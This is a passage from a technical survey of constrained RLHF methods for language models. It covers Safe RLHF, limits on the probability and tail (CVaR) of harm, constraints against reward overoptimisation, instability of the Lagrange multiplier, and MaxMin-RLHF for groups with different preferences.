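A limit has to be achievable, and the usual condition is that some policy at a finite KL distance from the reference policy has average harm strictly below $d$. If no policy can meet the limit, $\lambda$ grows without bound. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this with a simulated agent given an impossible rule, never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept rising until the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept training stable, though the agent still couldn't obey the rule. Maximising the lowest average doesn't have this problem, because it sets no limit.

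The proof also assumes that any mixture of two available policies is available, which is true if every answer's probability can vary freely. A large language model comes close to this, but a small one may not. In that case, even with the best weights, maximizing the weighted sum can produce a worse policy than the best one that meets the limit.

The KL penalty can also affect whether a weighted sum of rewards singles out the best policy. Suppose answer A scores 1 on both helpfulness and harm, answer B scores 0 on both, and average harm may be at most 0.5. Without a penalty, the best policy gives each answer half the time. But maximizing a weighted sum always gives A if $\lambda < 1$ and always gives B if $\lambda > 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ every mixture scores the same, so the reward does not favor the half-and-half policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana,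 Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where no linear combination of rewards leads to the desired policy, and solves the problem by giving the policy the current multipliers as input. With a KL penalty and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, the half-and-half policy is the only optimum at $\lambda = 1$.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method from safe reinforcement learning to language models. Its stated goal was to keep every answer's harm score at or below zero, but it limited the average score instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe.

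Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The harm model, which the paper calls a *cost model*, learned from both the rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. The labels fix zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, much as Meta's extra loss term did for Llama 2.

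Training alternates between a PPO step on the policy and an update to the multiplier,

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar c_k - d\big),$$

where $\bar c_k$ is a moving average of recent harm scores and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The combined reward is $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$, so the two weights add up to one and neither can grow without limit. The KL penalty isn't rescaled in the same way, so a higher $\lambda$ also weakens the pull of helpfulness relative to the penalty. The trained policy therefore aims at a weighted sum that meets the limit, but not exactly the optimum derived above.

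The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. The limit on average harm was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that succeeded.

According to human annotators, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, but new data and attack prompts contributed to these gains along with the limit. A limit of −3 on the average also doesn't guarantee that every answer meets it. If 90% of answers score −3.7 and 10% score +3, the average is −3.03, which is within the limit.

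A separate test compared the first round of Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 and above, and of 0.5 and below, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than Safe RLHF. This is surprising because, in theory, a fixed weight equal to the final $\lambda$ has the same ideal policy. The best fixed weight may lie between the ones tested, or a weight that changes during training may help PPO find a better policy. A developer may also find it easier to choose a limit on harm than a weight.

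Later work has extended the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update of $\lambda$ for models that also take images as input. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the trained multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against harm while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

### Limiting the probability or the tail of harm

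How well Safe RLHF controls average harm depends on how well training works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets the limit with high probability. The guarantee still applies only to the average, so the model with 5% harmful answers could pass.

One way to catch that model is to give safe answers no credit for being extra safe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines an answer as safe only if its own harm score is at most zero. A developer can score each answer 1 if it fails this test and 0 if it passes, then limit the average of those scores, which is the probability of harm. The same Lagrangian argument applies, but the harm tilt is now 1 for safe answers and $\exp(-\lambda/\beta)$ for harmful ones, so the reward has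 a jump of height $\lambda$ but no interaction. A limit of 1% would reject the model in the opening example, but it would count a mildly harmful answer and a catastrophic one as equally bad.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the average harm of the worst share $\alpha$ of answers. In the opening example it is 1.9 for the worst 5% and 0.9 for the worst 10%, although the overall average is zero. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, limits this quantity instead of the mean. A standard formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev expresses it through ordinary averages:

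$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c) = \min_t\Big\{\,t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - t,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

At the best value of $t$, a limit on CVaR is a limit on the average of $\max(c-t,0)$. The reward becomes $r - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(c-t,0)$, which penalises harm steeply above $t$ and not at all below it. The kink is in the harm term alone, so the tilt still separates into one factor for helpfulness and one for harm. But $t$ depends on the policy, so training has to find it along with $\lambda$.

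A developer can apply the same idea to the objective instead of to a limit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Chaudhary and colleagues that maximises the average reward of the lowest-scoring share of responses.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the distribution of the trained model's harm scores with the starting model's, percentile by percentile, and require the weighted total improvement to reach a set amount. CVaR weighting counts only the worst answers, uniform weighting counts all percentiles equally, and exponential weighting gives steadily more weight to the worse ones.

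They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model three times per method and set Safe RLHF's limit to require a comparable improvement. The table's second column shows the share of safe answers according to the harm model used in training. The last two columns show comparisons with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful answer in each comparison.

| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
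|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Uniform weighting | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Exponential weighting | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| CVaR weighting | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

The starting model gave safe answers 55% of the time. CVaR weighting scored best on the harm model used in training, and its results hardly varied between runs. Its average harm was higher than Safe RLHF's but its tail harm was lower, so a method can do better on the tail while doing worse on the mean. It was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, as scored by the reward model. Exponential weighting kept helpfulness about equal to Safe RLHF's and may be the better compromise. The HarmBench results are less certain, because many win and loss rates varied by 5 to 10 points between runs.

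The percentile rule adds up the improvements but doesn't subtract the losses at percentiles that got worse. With uniform weighting and a required improvement of 10, a policy could improve 95% of the distribution by 11 points, make the worst 5% more harmful, and still meet the requirement. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires these losses to vanish, and report that they typically do near the end of training.

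Sometimes no useful policy can meet a limit on the tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a study of simulated navigation and movement, found policies that met the limit on average while a small share of episodes went far over it. In the navigation tasks, tightening control of the tail made the reward collapse before the tail met the limit. Safe episodes either earned little or were too rare. A language model can nearly always refuse, so its developer can usually meet a limit on the tail but may have to accept many more refusals.

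### Limits that stop a reward from rising too far

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used limits for a different purpose, to prevent overoptimisation, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They looked for the level of each score beyond which quality starts to fall, called the *proxy point*, and trained the model to raise the score only to that level.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. Instead of collecting human ratings, they measured quality with an average of other metrics of wording and diversity. When they maximised either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. The pair of reward levels that gave the highest quality differed from the two separate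 peaks, because the rewards were correlated and raising one also changed the other.

Their most successful version reverses the usual problem. It keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy, subject to each average reward being equal to its proxy point $\theta_i$. The Lagrangian is $-\mathrm{KL} + \sum_i \xi_i(\mathbb{E}[r_i] - \theta_i)$, and its solution is again a product of tilts,

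$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\prod_i \exp\big(\xi_i\, r_i(x,y)\big).$$

There is no separate $\beta$ to choose, because the multipliers set the strength of each tilt. With an equality constraint, a multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down after it overshoots. A second version only requires each average to reach its proxy point. Its intent score kept rising past that point, which may explain why it finished slightly behind the equality version.

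Both versions beat PPO with fixed weights when all the methods had the same number of tuning runs. When training ran three times as long as the tuning runs, the version with equalities was more stable than PPO. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse. Another version, which maximised the weighted sum without letting it exceed the proxy points, did less well, apparently because these two demands made training unstable.

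Finding the proxy points requires some access to true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this work by searching for the targets during a single run, though the search sometimes stopped at a local optimum. The limits also apply only to averages, so a policy could hit its target with a mixture of poor replies and replies that exploit the score. All of this evidence comes from a small model and automatic measures. Dai and colleagues later used the method, with a learned reward model, as a baseline, and BSPO outperformed it.

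### Why λ oscillates

The multiplier $\lambda$ responds to harm that has already happened. It rises as long as average harm is above the limit, so it is highest when harm falls to the limit. The policy therefore keeps becoming more cautious than the limit requires. Then $\lambda$ falls, and harm can rise above the limit again.

A weak KL penalty makes this worse. The average harm of $\pi_\lambda$ changes with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the variance of harm among answers to the same prompt, divided by $\beta$. In the example with answers A and B, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.9 raises the share of harmful answers from 50% to 73% at $\beta = 0.1$, and to more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.01$.

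Under the update rule in Safe RLHF, $\lambda$ takes a long time to recover if it has fallen very low during a safe period. With $\alpha = 0.04$, as in the paper's later rounds, and average harm 2 points above the limit, $\lambda$ grows by about 8% per update when it is 1 but by only 0.8% when it is 0.1. The moving average of harm scores smooths out noise but also delays the response.

Moskovitz and colleagues faced similar instability. They limited the multipliers to a fixed range and used little momentum in their updates, because momentum kept a multiplier high after the policy had met its target. They also measured violations from the actual rewards in each episode rather than from value estimates, which were unreliable early in training.

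These fixes help in practice, but the standard theory guarantees convergence only for the averages of the policies and multipliers over training. Developers normally deploy the final policy, which may come from a point when $\lambda$ was too low. Measuring harm again with $\lambda$ frozen, or choosing among several late checkpoints, would be a sensible precaution.

### MaxMin-RLHF for groups with different preferences

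Maximizing the lowest average is a more natural goal when the averages belong to different groups of people. A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns a mixture of their preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplied. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the resulting policy must serve a group less well than the best policy for that group would. The lower bound on this shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

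The method first sorts people into groups without using group labels. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. Reinforcement learning then maximises the lowest average reward among the groups. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average and makes a PPO update on that group's reward. Over many steps, each group's share of the updates acts as its weight $w_i$.

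In a first test with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on one reward model gave positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF gave reviews that were both positive and short.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. As the ratio between the two groups grew to ten to one, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's preferences fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the original model on 50 prompts, as judged by GPT-4 using each group's preferences. There were three pairs of groups, and group B is the one that becomes a minority.

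| Training | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the 10:1 baseline by 10 to 15 points for group B and did no worse for group A. However, its reward models seem to have been trained on an even mix of the two groups, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. In that row, its advantage for group B is 8 points in one pair and 2 to 3 in the others. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

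MaxMin-RLHF compares averages over all prompts, so it can serve a group badly on some prompts. Son and colleagues' decoding method sets its weights separately for each prompt.

Arbitrary offsets can also distort the choice of the worst-off group. If one reward model's scores happen to be five points lower on average, the group it represents can look worst off throughout training and receive every update, even if its members are already satisfied. Measuring each group's reward relative to the reference policy's average would remove the offset, but it would also change the goal from raising the lowest level of satisfaction to raising the smallest improvement.
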